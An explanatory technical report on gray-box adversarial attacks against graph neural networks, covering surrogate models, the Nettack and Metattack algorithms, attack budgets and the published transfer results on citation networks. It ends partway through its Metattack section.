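# Gray-box attacks on graph neural networks: surrogate models, transfer, and what they show about a defence's robustness

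## What does a gray-box attacker know, and what can it change?

A graph neural network is a model that makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a social network, from the data attached to each node and the links between nodes. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the predictions wrong. In a gray-box attack, the attacker sees the graph and the labels used to train the model, but not the model itself, which is called the victim model. The attacker therefore trains a separate model, called the surrogate model, on the same data, looks for changes to the graph that fool the surrogate, and relies on those changes to fool the victim as well.

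In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they described as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes carry data. Gray-box attacks have since been used both to represent real adversaries, such as a fraudster who wants to pass for an honest customer, and to test defences. In such a test, a researcher attacks a surrogate, gives the altered graph to the defended model and reports the accuracy that remains. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which proposes one such defence, calls gray-box poisoning of the whole graph the commonly used scenario. A defended model may score well on this test because the defence withstands attack, or because an attack designed for the surrogate doesn't transfer to it.

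### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

The edges of a graph with $N$ nodes form an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. The nodes' data form a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node. In node classification, a few nodes have known class labels, and the task is to predict the classes of the rest. A typical example is Cora, a widely used citation network. It has 2,708 documents in seven classes, 5,429 citation links, and 1,433 features per document that record the words in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on 20 labelled documents per class, or 140 in total, which is about 5% of the nodes.

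Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), became the standard undefended model. With two layers it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-\frac12}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-\frac12}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees with that extra link included, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights that training adjusts. Multiplying $X$ by $W^{(0)}$ turns each node's features into a list of hidden values. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each list with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. ReLU sets negative values to zero, the second layer repeats the mixing with new weights, and softmax converts the result into probabilities, so that $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training minimises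 the cross-entropy over the set $V_L$ of labelled nodes,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v},$$

where $c_v$ is the known class of $v$.

An attacker can exploit $\hat{A}$, whose entry for two linked nodes is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself. A document with a single citation link has $d=2$, so its own values enter the sum with weight 1/2. Adding one link raises $d$ to 3, which cuts that weight to 1/3 and brings the new neighbour's values into the sum. The same addition would have little effect on a document with a hundred links. Because two layers use information from up to two steps away, a change to a node's neighbours can alter its prediction even if the attacker never touches the node itself.

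The edges matter a great deal to such a model. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 79.8% for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for an ordinary two-layer network that uses the features but not the graph. An attacker who can alter edges can try to remove this benefit or use the edges to mislead the model.

### The attacker's problem

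On Cora and similar graphs, the documents that the model must classify are in the graph during training, with their features and links but without their labels. This is called transductive learning. An evasion attack changes the graph after the victim model has been trained, while a poisoning attack changes it before. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion, which assumes fixed weights, is "not realistic" in the transductive case, because the operator has to train the model on the graph that contains the manipulated nodes. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a 2018 survey by Sun, Dou and colleagues, found that most existing attacks at the time were poisoning attacks.

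The argument does not cover a detector that an operator trains once and then applies for months to accounts that join later. Those accounts were not in the training graph, and an attacker can act after training. Sun and colleagues themselves noted that such applications are common in practice and that few studies had addressed them.

A single formula covers both cases. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation on two levels, which in slightly simplified notation reads

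$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G_{\text{fit}})\big).$$

The attacker picks an altered graph $G'$ from the permitted set $\Phi(G)$ on the outer level. The operator fits the victim $f$ to a graph $G_{\text{fit}}$ on the inner level and obtains the weights $\theta^*$. $G_{\text{fit}}$ is the altered graph $G'$ in a poisoning attack and the original graph $G$ in an evasion attack. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the victim's predictions are bad, and a common choice is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.

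An experiment by Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, shows how much the effects of poisoning and evasion can differ. They altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, another citation network, with a poisoning attack and then swapped weights and graphs. Weights learned on the clean graph lost only a little accuracy on the altered one. Weights learned on the altered graph did badly even on the clean graph. The harm therefore came through training, and a test with fixed weights would have missed most of it. This doesn't show that evasion is weak in general, because they designed these changes for poisoning.

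This problem is hard to solve exactly, so practical attacks use approximations. The inner solution $\theta^*$ changes whenever the graph does, so in principle the attacker would have to retrain a model to judge each candidate change. Edges are also either present or absent, so the attacker can't make the tiny adjustments used against image classifiers. Zügner and Günnemann's version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, which gives about 3.9 million pairs where an attacker could add or delete an edge, and there are far too many ways to choose a few hundred of those pairs to try them all.

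What keeps the attacker from simply rewriting the graph is the budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges it may change:

$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

The left-hand side counts the entries in which the old and new adjacency matrices differ. An undirected edge fills two entries, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, which explains the factor of two. In *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) report that researchers commonly regard changes to less than 5% of the edges as inconspicuous. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so 5% is about 399 edges.

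The figure is a convention, and it is unclear what it measures. People can't check a graph of several thousand nodes by eye as they can a photograph, and Zügner and colleagues doubted that limiting the number of changes was enough to keep an attack hidden. They also required the altered graph to keep roughly the original distribution of links per node. Zügner and Günnemann adopted that rule and also prohibited removing a node's last link.

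Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack, such as Zügner and colleagues' Nettack, aims to change the prediction for one chosen node or a handful. An untargeted attack, such as Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack, aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. In the formula, the two differ only in which nodes enter $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$.

Jin and colleagues list three kinds of change an attacker can make, each of which can have its own budget. It can alter node features, add or delete edges between existing nodes, or inject new nodes and link them to old ones. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls, and require every changed edge to touch an attacker node. They call an attack direct if the attacker controls the target, and an influencer attack if it controls only other nodes. Their example of the latter is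 a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change how the model classifies an account he does not control. Jin and colleagues note in their account of Nettack that influencer attacks do less damage than direct ones for the same budget.

### White, gray and black boxes

The two-level problem contains the victim $f$ and its weights $\theta^*$. Whether an attacker can work with them directly depends on its access, for which Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels:

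- White-box: the attacker has the victim's parameters, the graph and features on which it trains, and the labels.
- Gray-box: the attacker lacks the victim's parameters but has the training labels, and can use the training data to fit surrogate models.
- Black-box: the attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels. It has the adjacency matrix and the features, and it can query the victim and observe the output.

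A gray-box attacker doesn't always have more access than a black-box attacker, although the names suggest it. The gray-box attacker has training labels and doesn't need to query the victim model, while the black-box attacker has no labels and depends on queries.

Because a gray-box attacker doesn't have the victim model, it solves the two-level problem using the surrogate instead. It finds the graph on which the surrogate, once trained, does worst, and leaves that graph for the victim's operator to use. This is a transfer attack, meaning that the attacker computes it on one model and applies it unchanged to another. The optimisation doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on the victim. That depends on whether the two models respond to edges in similar ways, and if they don't, part of the budget is wasted.

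Other authors use the three names differently, sometimes for the same attack. *PEANUT* (2026) lists Nettack among white-box methods that need the victim's parameters and gradients, whereas Jin and colleagues classify it as gray-box. The mix-up is understandable because Nettack has full access to a model, but that model is the surrogate. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) gives its attacker the graph, some of the labels and a surrogate, and calls the attack black-box. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) uses "transfer-based black-box" for gradient attacks through a surrogate; its own black-box attacker has no surrogate and sends the victim a limited number of queries. Zügner and Günnemann used the term "limited-knowledge" attacks.

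Papers also use the term gray-box differently. In Liu and Li (2025), *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, a gray-box attacker sees only a small part of the training data. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), the attacker knows part of the model, such as a subset of its parameters. An attacker with that knowledge may not need a surrogate.

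In this report, a gray-box attacker has the graph, its node features and the training labels, but not the victim model's architecture or parameters. Nettack and Metattack both fit this definition, whatever a given paper calls them. Lan and Yuan's attack does not, and the attack of Choi and colleagues is borderline because its attacker has only some of the labels.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) adopts the gray-box setting on the ground that it balances realism with the ability to diagnose weaknesses. Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker all the data for a different reason, to make their analysis hold in the worst case. But their default attacker knows nothing about the victim model, so the analysis covers the worst case only for knowledge of the data. That ignorance may suit a study of real adversaries, but a researcher testing a new defence has the defence at hand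 and could attack it directly. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* accordingly pairs its gray-box test with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### What a fraudster could know

Papers on these attacks often use fraud detection as an example. Jin and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to customers with good credit. Choi and colleagues simulate gangs that commit three kinds of fraud (spam reviews, fake news and false medical insurance claims). The gangs add nodes to the graph so that the detector classifies their existing nodes as benign.

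Much of the review platform's graph is public, since anyone can read who reviewed which product, when, and in what words. Liu and Li describe a related case in which the victim's operator trains on public data collected from a social network. The attacker can draw on the same data, and fake accounts planted in advance end up in the training set. In that case, poisoning is feasible and the attacker could plausibly know the graph. But a platform can also link accounts through data that outsiders can't see, such as shared devices or payment details, and then the attacker has only part of the operator's graph. The easiest assumption to accept is that the attacker doesn't know the victim model, because a platform has every reason to keep its detector secret.

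The assumption about what a gray-box attacker knows is weakest for the training labels. For a fraud detector, these labels are the platform's findings about which accounts are fraudulent. An outsider might infer some of them from suspended accounts, or from what happens to its own accounts, but is unlikely to infer them all. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that access to training labels is "not always practical" and give this as the reason for studying black-box attacks. Most experiments use citation networks, where this is hardly a problem because the label is a paper's subject.

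An attacker without labels can still train a surrogate, but needs other data and some access to the victim or knowledge of it. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023) has the attacker collect a different dataset, query the victim for labels, and train a surrogate on the answers. The attacker therefore needs access to the victim's output instead of the original labels. *FRAUDability* (2023) studies financial fraud detectors that are not graph models. Its attacker fits a surrogate to substitute data but is assumed to know what kind of learning algorithm the detector uses. Neither attacker is gray-box in the sense adopted above.

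The usual assumption that an attacker can freely alter edges is also doubtful. A fraudster can open accounts, link them to others and delete its own links, but it cannot add or remove a link between two strangers. Choi and colleagues chose node injection because changing existing structure requires privileged access, and Lan and Yuan make the same objection. An untargeted attack that may flip any edge therefore describes someone with write access to the platform's records better than an ordinary customer. Attacks confined to nodes the attacker controls, as in the scheme of Zügner and colleagues, avoid this problem.

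Some evidence suggests that an attacker who sees only part of the graph does less damage. Zügner and Günnemann started from the labelled nodes, 10% of the graph, and added random neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes. They computed the attack on this portion alone and applied the changes to the full graph. With 10% of the edges changed, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%. Their strongest method with the whole graph in view had reached 24.5% with only 5% of the edges changed. On Citeseer, another citation network, the restricted attack moved the GCN's error rate only from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error, but it raised that of a second model, the column network, from 28.3% to 31.4%. The attacker still had every training label in all of these runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work without the labels, which are the knowledge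 a fraudster is least likely to have.

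## How can a surrogate be used to change the prediction for one node?

Nettack, the targeted attack introduced by Zügner and colleagues, trains a simplified GCN once, on the unaltered graph, and keeps the weights fixed while it searches, rather than retraining the model for every change it considers. The attacker can change both edges and features. The features are binary (on Cora-ML, each entry records whether a word occurs in a paper's abstract), and each edge or feature entry that the attacker flips uses one unit of the budget.

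### A GCN without its non-linearity

The surrogate is the two-layer GCN with the ReLU step taken out. With nothing between them, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2 X W\big).$$

Each row of $XW$ contains one node's class scores, computed from its own features. Multiplying by $\hat{A}^2$ gives each node a weighted sum of the scores of all nodes within two steps of it. The softmax does not change the ranking of the classes, and the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so the attacker drops the softmax and works with the scores.

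Let $v_0$ be the target and $c_{\text{old}}$ its true class. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s(A,X) = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is negative while the surrogate classifies the target correctly and positive once any wrong class is ahead. The attacker doesn't mind which wrong class that is.

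Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed during the search, so it computes an evasion attack on the surrogate. But Zügner and colleagues test it mainly as a poisoning attack, by training the victim on the altered graph. In a 2019 summary of the work, they justify keeping the weights fixed on the grounds that this makes the problem easier to optimise and the changes still do great damage after retraining.

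### One change at a time

A simplified example with one averaging step instead of two shows what the attacker looks for. Let a node's evidence be the score computed from its own features for the target's true class, minus the score for one particular wrong class. The model averages the evidence of the target and its neighbours with equal weights, and classifies the target correctly if the mean is positive. Suppose the target has evidence +1 and its two neighbours have +2 and +1.

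| Change | Mean evidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.33 | correct |
| Add an edge to a node with −5 | (1 + 2 + 1 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 | wrong |
| Add an edge to a node with −3 | (1 + 2 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 | correct |
| Delete the edge to the neighbour with +2 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | correct |

With a budget of one edge change, only adding the edge to the −5 node changes the prediction. If the graph has no such node, the attacker can add the edge to the −3 node and then delete the edge to the +2 neighbour, which brings the mean to −0.33.

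The number of neighbours also matters. A target with twenty neighbours and the same starting mean of 1.33 has 21 values that add up to 28. One edge to a −5 node lowers its mean only to 1.05, and the attacker needs six such edges to flip the prediction.

Nettack does the same thing with the real surrogate. At each step it lists the edge and feature changes that its rules permit, computes what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after each one, and makes the change with the highest value. It then repeats the process on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. This greedy search picks the best single change at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best set of changes for the budget.

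### Why each score is cheap and exact

On Cora-ML, an attacker who may change only the target's own edges has 2,809 candidates at every step. Linearity makes it practical to score them all. Edge changes don't affect $XW$, so the attacker computes that matrix once. What does change is the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$, which contains the weight of every other node in the target's sum. For two different nodes $u$ and $v$, with $d$ again counting a node's neighbours plus the node itself,

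$$\big[\hat{A}^2\big]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\left(\frac{A_{uv}}{d_u} + \frac{A_{uv}}{d_v} + \sum_k \frac{A_{uk}A_{kv}}{d_k}\right).$$

The first two terms in the bracket come from a direct link between $u$ and $v$, and the sum comes from the neighbours they share. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only $d_m$, $d_n$ and $A_{mn}$, so at most two terms of the sum can change, those for $k=m$ and $k=n$. The attacker subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, which takes the same small number of operations regardless of the graph's size. The attacker needs to do this only for nodes within two steps of the target, because all other entries in the row are zero.

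Features are simpler still. For a fixed wrong class $c$, adding feature $i$ to node $u$ changes the margin by

$$\big[\hat{A}^2\big]_{v_0u}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\big).$$

A word is useful to the attacker if the surrogate associates it with the wrong class and the node that receives it has a large weight in the target's sum. Zügner and colleagues give the total running time as $O\big(\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot t + D)\big)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacker nodes, $t$ is the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood and $D$ is the number of features.

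Nettack computes the effect of changing an edge all the way from 0 to 1, so it avoids the error that comes from choosing edges by the gradient of the loss. The gradient is more familiar, but it describes only the effect of a tiny change. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, the two often differed, in some cases even in sign, which determines whether an edge would help or hurt the attacker.

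The scores are exact only for the surrogate. They don't account for the victim's differences, which may include a ReLU, different layers and weights learned from the altered graph. Implementations can also differ from the model that the attacker trained. The version of Nettack in GreatX, a software library of graph attacks, multiplies the surrogate's weight matrices together and ignores any bias terms, but warns that a surrogate with bias terms may not be a perfect choice.

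### Limits on degrees and features

Zügner and colleagues restrict the changes further so that the altered graph resembles the original. In many real networks the number of links per node roughly follows a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$: most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Nettack estimates the exponent from the list $\mathcal{D}_G$ of all degrees of at least $d_{\min}$,

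$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |\mathcal{D}_G|\left[\sum_{d_i \in \mathcal{D}_G} \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1},$$

and does the same for the altered graph $G'$ and for the two lists combined. It then compares how well two separate power laws fit the degrees with how well a single shared one does:

$$\Lambda = 2\big[\,l(\mathcal{D}_G) + l(\mathcal{D}_{G'}) - l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{comb}})\,\big],$$

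where $l$ is the log-likelihood under the fitted law. Nettack permits a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would tolerate values up to 3.84, and two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases. That makes the rule sound stricter than it is. The two degree lists here are not independent. They come from nearly the same graph, and $\Lambda$ is exactly zero before the first change.

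The formula for $l$ in the conference paper had a sign error. Zügner and colleagues list it as fixed in the paper and the code as of December 2021, and the erratum mentions no changed results.

The second limit concerns features. The attacker may delete words freely but may add a word only if it fits the words already there. Imagine picking one of a paper's words at random and then moving at random to one of the words that occur together with it somewhere in the data. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, the chance of arriving at word $i$ is

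$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur together with $j$. Nettack requires this chance to be more than half of the largest possible value, which a word would reach by occurring together with every word in the paper. Very common words count for little because they have so many partners.

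With the limit in place, the words Nettack added to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", and "bayesian" already occurred 28 times in that class. Without the limit, they included "david", which did not occur in the class. The attack still succeeded on the surrogate under both limits. Without the degree test, the degree distribution moved further from the original as the attacker made more changes.

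These rules may not keep an attack hidden or leave the target's proper class unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that one can rewire a whole graph without changing its degree distribution by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges. They also object that most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even a small budget can cut a node off from its original neighbourhood. The budget that Zügner and colleagues used allows four changes for a paper with two links, enough to replace both.

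Gosch and colleagues measured how often such changes alter a node's most likely class. They generated artificial graphs from a known random process, so they could calculate that class exactly. For most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many altered graphs in which a different class was the most likely. A model is arguably right to change its prediction on such a graph.

This objection is weaker for a fraudster, whose account stays fraudulent whatever it links to. Misclassifying the account is a real error that the attacker profits from. But the error may not reveal a flaw in the particular model, since any classifier that relies on links would perform poorly once an attacker had replaced all of them.

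### Results on three victim models

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on the largest connected part of each of three networks: Cora-ML, Citeseer (2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges) and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with 1,222 nodes, 16,714 edges and no node features. They labelled 20% of the nodes, used half of those to train the surrogate and the other half to decide when to stop training, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

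For each split, they chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget was $\Delta = d_{v_0} + 2$, where $d_{v_0}$ here is the target's number of links. They then trained each victim ten times on every altered graph.

The three victim models were DeepWalk and two graph neural networks that learn from labels, a GCN and the column network (CLN). DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and uses them to learn a vector for each node. A logistic regression then classifies the nodes from these vectors. DeepWalk ignores node features, so the attacker changed only edges.

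The table below gives the share of targets that the victim models classified correctly, from Zügner and colleagues' conference poster. "Gradient" chooses the target's edges by the gradient, "Random" adds edges from the target to random nodes of other classes, and "Indirect" is Nettack without access to the target.

| Network | Victim | Clean | Nettack | Gradient | Random | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
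| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| | CLN | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| | CLN | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| | CLN | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

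The paper appears to swap the clean values of CLN and DeepWalk. Zügner and colleagues gave 83.8% for DeepWalk on Cora-ML in their conference talk, which agrees with the poster. The 2019 summary differs in a few places, most of all for CLN on PolBlogs, where it has a clean value of 0.82 instead of 0.63.

The GCN misclassified almost every target, which is unsurprising because the surrogate is a GCN with one step missing. The result for DeepWalk is stronger evidence of transfer. DeepWalk has no graph convolutions and learns its description of the nodes without labels, yet edges chosen using the linear surrogate reduced its accuracy on the Cora-ML targets to 2%. Both methods rely on linked nodes tending to be alike, and a few edges to nodes of the wrong class probably hurt any method that relies on this.

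An attacker can do some of the damage without a surrogate. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes caused about a third of the GCN's total loss of accuracy on Cora-ML and about two thirds on PolBlogs, where it did more harm than the gradient attack. The surrogate accounts for the rest, which on Cora-ML is the drop in accuracy from 0.61 to 0.01.

CLN resisted the attack better on every dataset. It still classified 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs, where Nettack did only a little better than random edges. CLN may be more robust, or the changes may work less well against it because the attacker computed them for a GCN. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody attacked CLN directly.

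The GCN misclassified almost every target of the direct attack, whether its weights stayed fixed or it was retrained on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues concluded that the linear surrogate approximates the retrained, non-linear GCN well enough. That seems fair for a direct attack on a single node with this budget.

### Attacks through other nodes

A direct attack can be as simple as a company buying followers or rewriting its own website. In an indirect (influencer) attack, bad evidence has to reach the target through other nodes, which the model's second averaging step makes possible.

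Zügner and colleagues also tested an indirect attack, in which the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.67. This was a much smaller drop than under direct attack, and smaller even than the drop from attaching random edges to the target. On PolBlogs the indirect attack had almost no effect, lowering DeepWalk's share from 0.92 to 0.91.

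The density of the networks may explain the difference. The average node has between three and four links in Citeseer, between five and six in Cora-ML, and about 27 in PolBlogs. Five neighbours are therefore most of a typical neighbourhood in the two citation networks but a small part of one in PolBlogs. The choice of neighbours could matter too. GreatX picks those whose removal would reduce the target's margin the most, rather than choosing at random, so two studies that both report an indirect Nettack may have tested attackers of different strength.

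### Attacks with part of the graph

In another experiment, Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker only the part of Cora-ML nearest to the target. They started with the target's direct neighbours and moved outwards until the part reached a set share of the graph. The attacker trained its surrogate on this part and made its changes there. The researchers then trained a GCN on the full graph with those changes included.

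The direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, although it needed more changes than it did when the attacker could see the whole graph. The indirect attack needed the attacker to see about 75% of the graph to succeed.

The 10% was the most useful 10% an attacker could have. It amounts to about 280 nodes around the target, which will often include everything within two steps. The surrogate's score for the target doesn't depend on anything further away, so such an attacker mainly lacks the training data to learn good weights. A fraudster who can't see some of the graph close to the target is in a worse position.

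### What the 2018 tests leave open

GCN, CLN and DeepWalk were standard models at the time, and the results leave little doubt that an attacker without access to them could misdirect their predictions for individual nodes. However, none of the models had a defence, and Zügner and colleagues placed defences outside the paper's scope. The three graphs were also small.

The budget makes well-connected nodes look more vulnerable than they may be in practice. Zügner and colleagues reported that the share of correct predictions fell from 1.0 to 0.05 among targets with at least 100 links, but each of those targets had a budget of at least 102 changes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* instead allows one to five changes regardless of the target's degree, and adds the 10 best-connected and 10 least-connected correctly classified nodes to the targets. In these tests, the seven attacks,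 including Nettack, made on average only 5% to 28% of the predictions for high-degree nodes wrong, even though the models had no defence.

Nettack remained a strong attack on the kind of graph it was designed for. Changing a single edge made a retrained GCN misclassify about a third of the benchmark's targets on each of three citation networks. Averaged over budgets and victims, Nettack ranked first of the seven attacks on these networks.

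Nettack did badly on Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. One change by Nettack made the retrained GCN misclassify 2.8% of the targets on Squirrel, while another attack in the benchmark, PR-BCD, reached 70.3%. A surrogate that only averages over neighbours may represent such graphs poorly, though the benchmark does not isolate the cause. These GCNs were fragile, but a test with Nettack alone would have made them look robust. Nettack also failed to finish within the benchmark's 120-hour limit on a larger citation network with 169,343 nodes.

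Later studies still use Nettack, sometimes in a weaker form. By default, GreatX changes only edges and sets the budget to the target's degree. The 2018 experiments allowed two more changes than that, and also changed features on graphs that had them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack on LLaGA, which turns a node's surroundings into a sequence that a language model can process. The attacker computes Nettack's changes on a linearised two-layer GCN, and the victim's operator then retrains the component that translates the sequence for the language model. The surrogate is essentially the one from 2018, but LLaGA resembles it much less than a GCN does.

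The extended journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), identifies patterns in the changes Nettack makes and presents them as a first step towards detecting attacks. Defenders can use such patterns to remove the edges Nettack tends to add, but an attacker who knows they do this can choose other edges.

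## How can a surrogate be used to poison a whole graph before training?

Nettack trains its surrogate once and keeps the weights fixed, which works well enough when the attacker wants to change one prediction. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy over the whole test set gains more by corrupting training, because bad weights spoil predictions across the graph. Metattack, the untargeted attack that Zügner and Günnemann introduced, therefore retrains the surrogate after every change and calculates how changing each possible edge would affect the result of that training. It can also alter features, but nearly all of their experiments change only edges.

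### Differentiating through the surrogate's training

A hyperparameter is a setting that affects training but training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. If every training step is differentiable, a researcher can calculate how the final loss depends on a hyperparameter and use the result to tune it. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the trained model worse.

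The surrogate is the linearised two-layer GCN from Nettack, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$, except that the attacker now keeps the softmax. Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss that the attacker wants to be high once training is over. By the chain rule,

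$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The first term is the effect of an edge on the predictions while the weights stay as they are, and the second is its effect through the weights. The sum is the meta-gradient. Every training step uses the graph, so the derivative of the weights builds up step by step from $d\theta_0/dA = 0$:

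$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial A\,\partial\theta}(\theta_t, A),$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The last term is the graph's direct effect on step $t$, and the term before it carries forward the effects of all earlier steps. Writing out the steps in this way is known as unrolling the training.

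A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows why the second part of the meta-gradient matters. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the training loss is $\frac12(\theta - a)^2$, where $a$ is the strength of one edge. Training moves $\theta$ to $0.5a$ after one step and $0.75a$ after two, so its derivative with respect to $a$ is then 0.75. If the loss on a test node depends on $a$ only through $\theta$, an attacker who held the trained weight fixed would conclude that the edge has no effect. The same thing happens in a real graph when an edge joins two labelled nodes that are many steps away from the test node.

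The meta-gradient has one entry for each pair of nodes. A positive entry means that strengthening the link would raise the loss, so an attacker wants to add that edge if it is missing. An existing edge can only be deleted, which reverses the sign. The score of a change is therefore

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\left[\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA}\right]_{uv}.$$

(The main text of the paper defines the score with the gradient of the negated loss, which would make the highest score the worst choice. The pseudocode in its appendix agrees with the version here.)

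Metattack makes the permitted change with the highest score, gives the surrogate new random weights, trains it again on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget is used up. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges requires 399 training runs. Each run produces scores for all 3.9 million node pairs. Without the meta-gradient, the attacker would need a separate training run for every pair just to choose the first edge.

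Metattack's edge scores are approximate because they come from a gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change, but the attack adds or deletes whole edges. Nettack can calculate the exact effect of adding or deleting an edge only because its surrogate's weights are fixed.

### What to maximise without the test labels

The attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their classes. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for that loss. One, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes. They argued that a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. A model with a low training error can also do badly on new nodes if it has merely memorised its training data.

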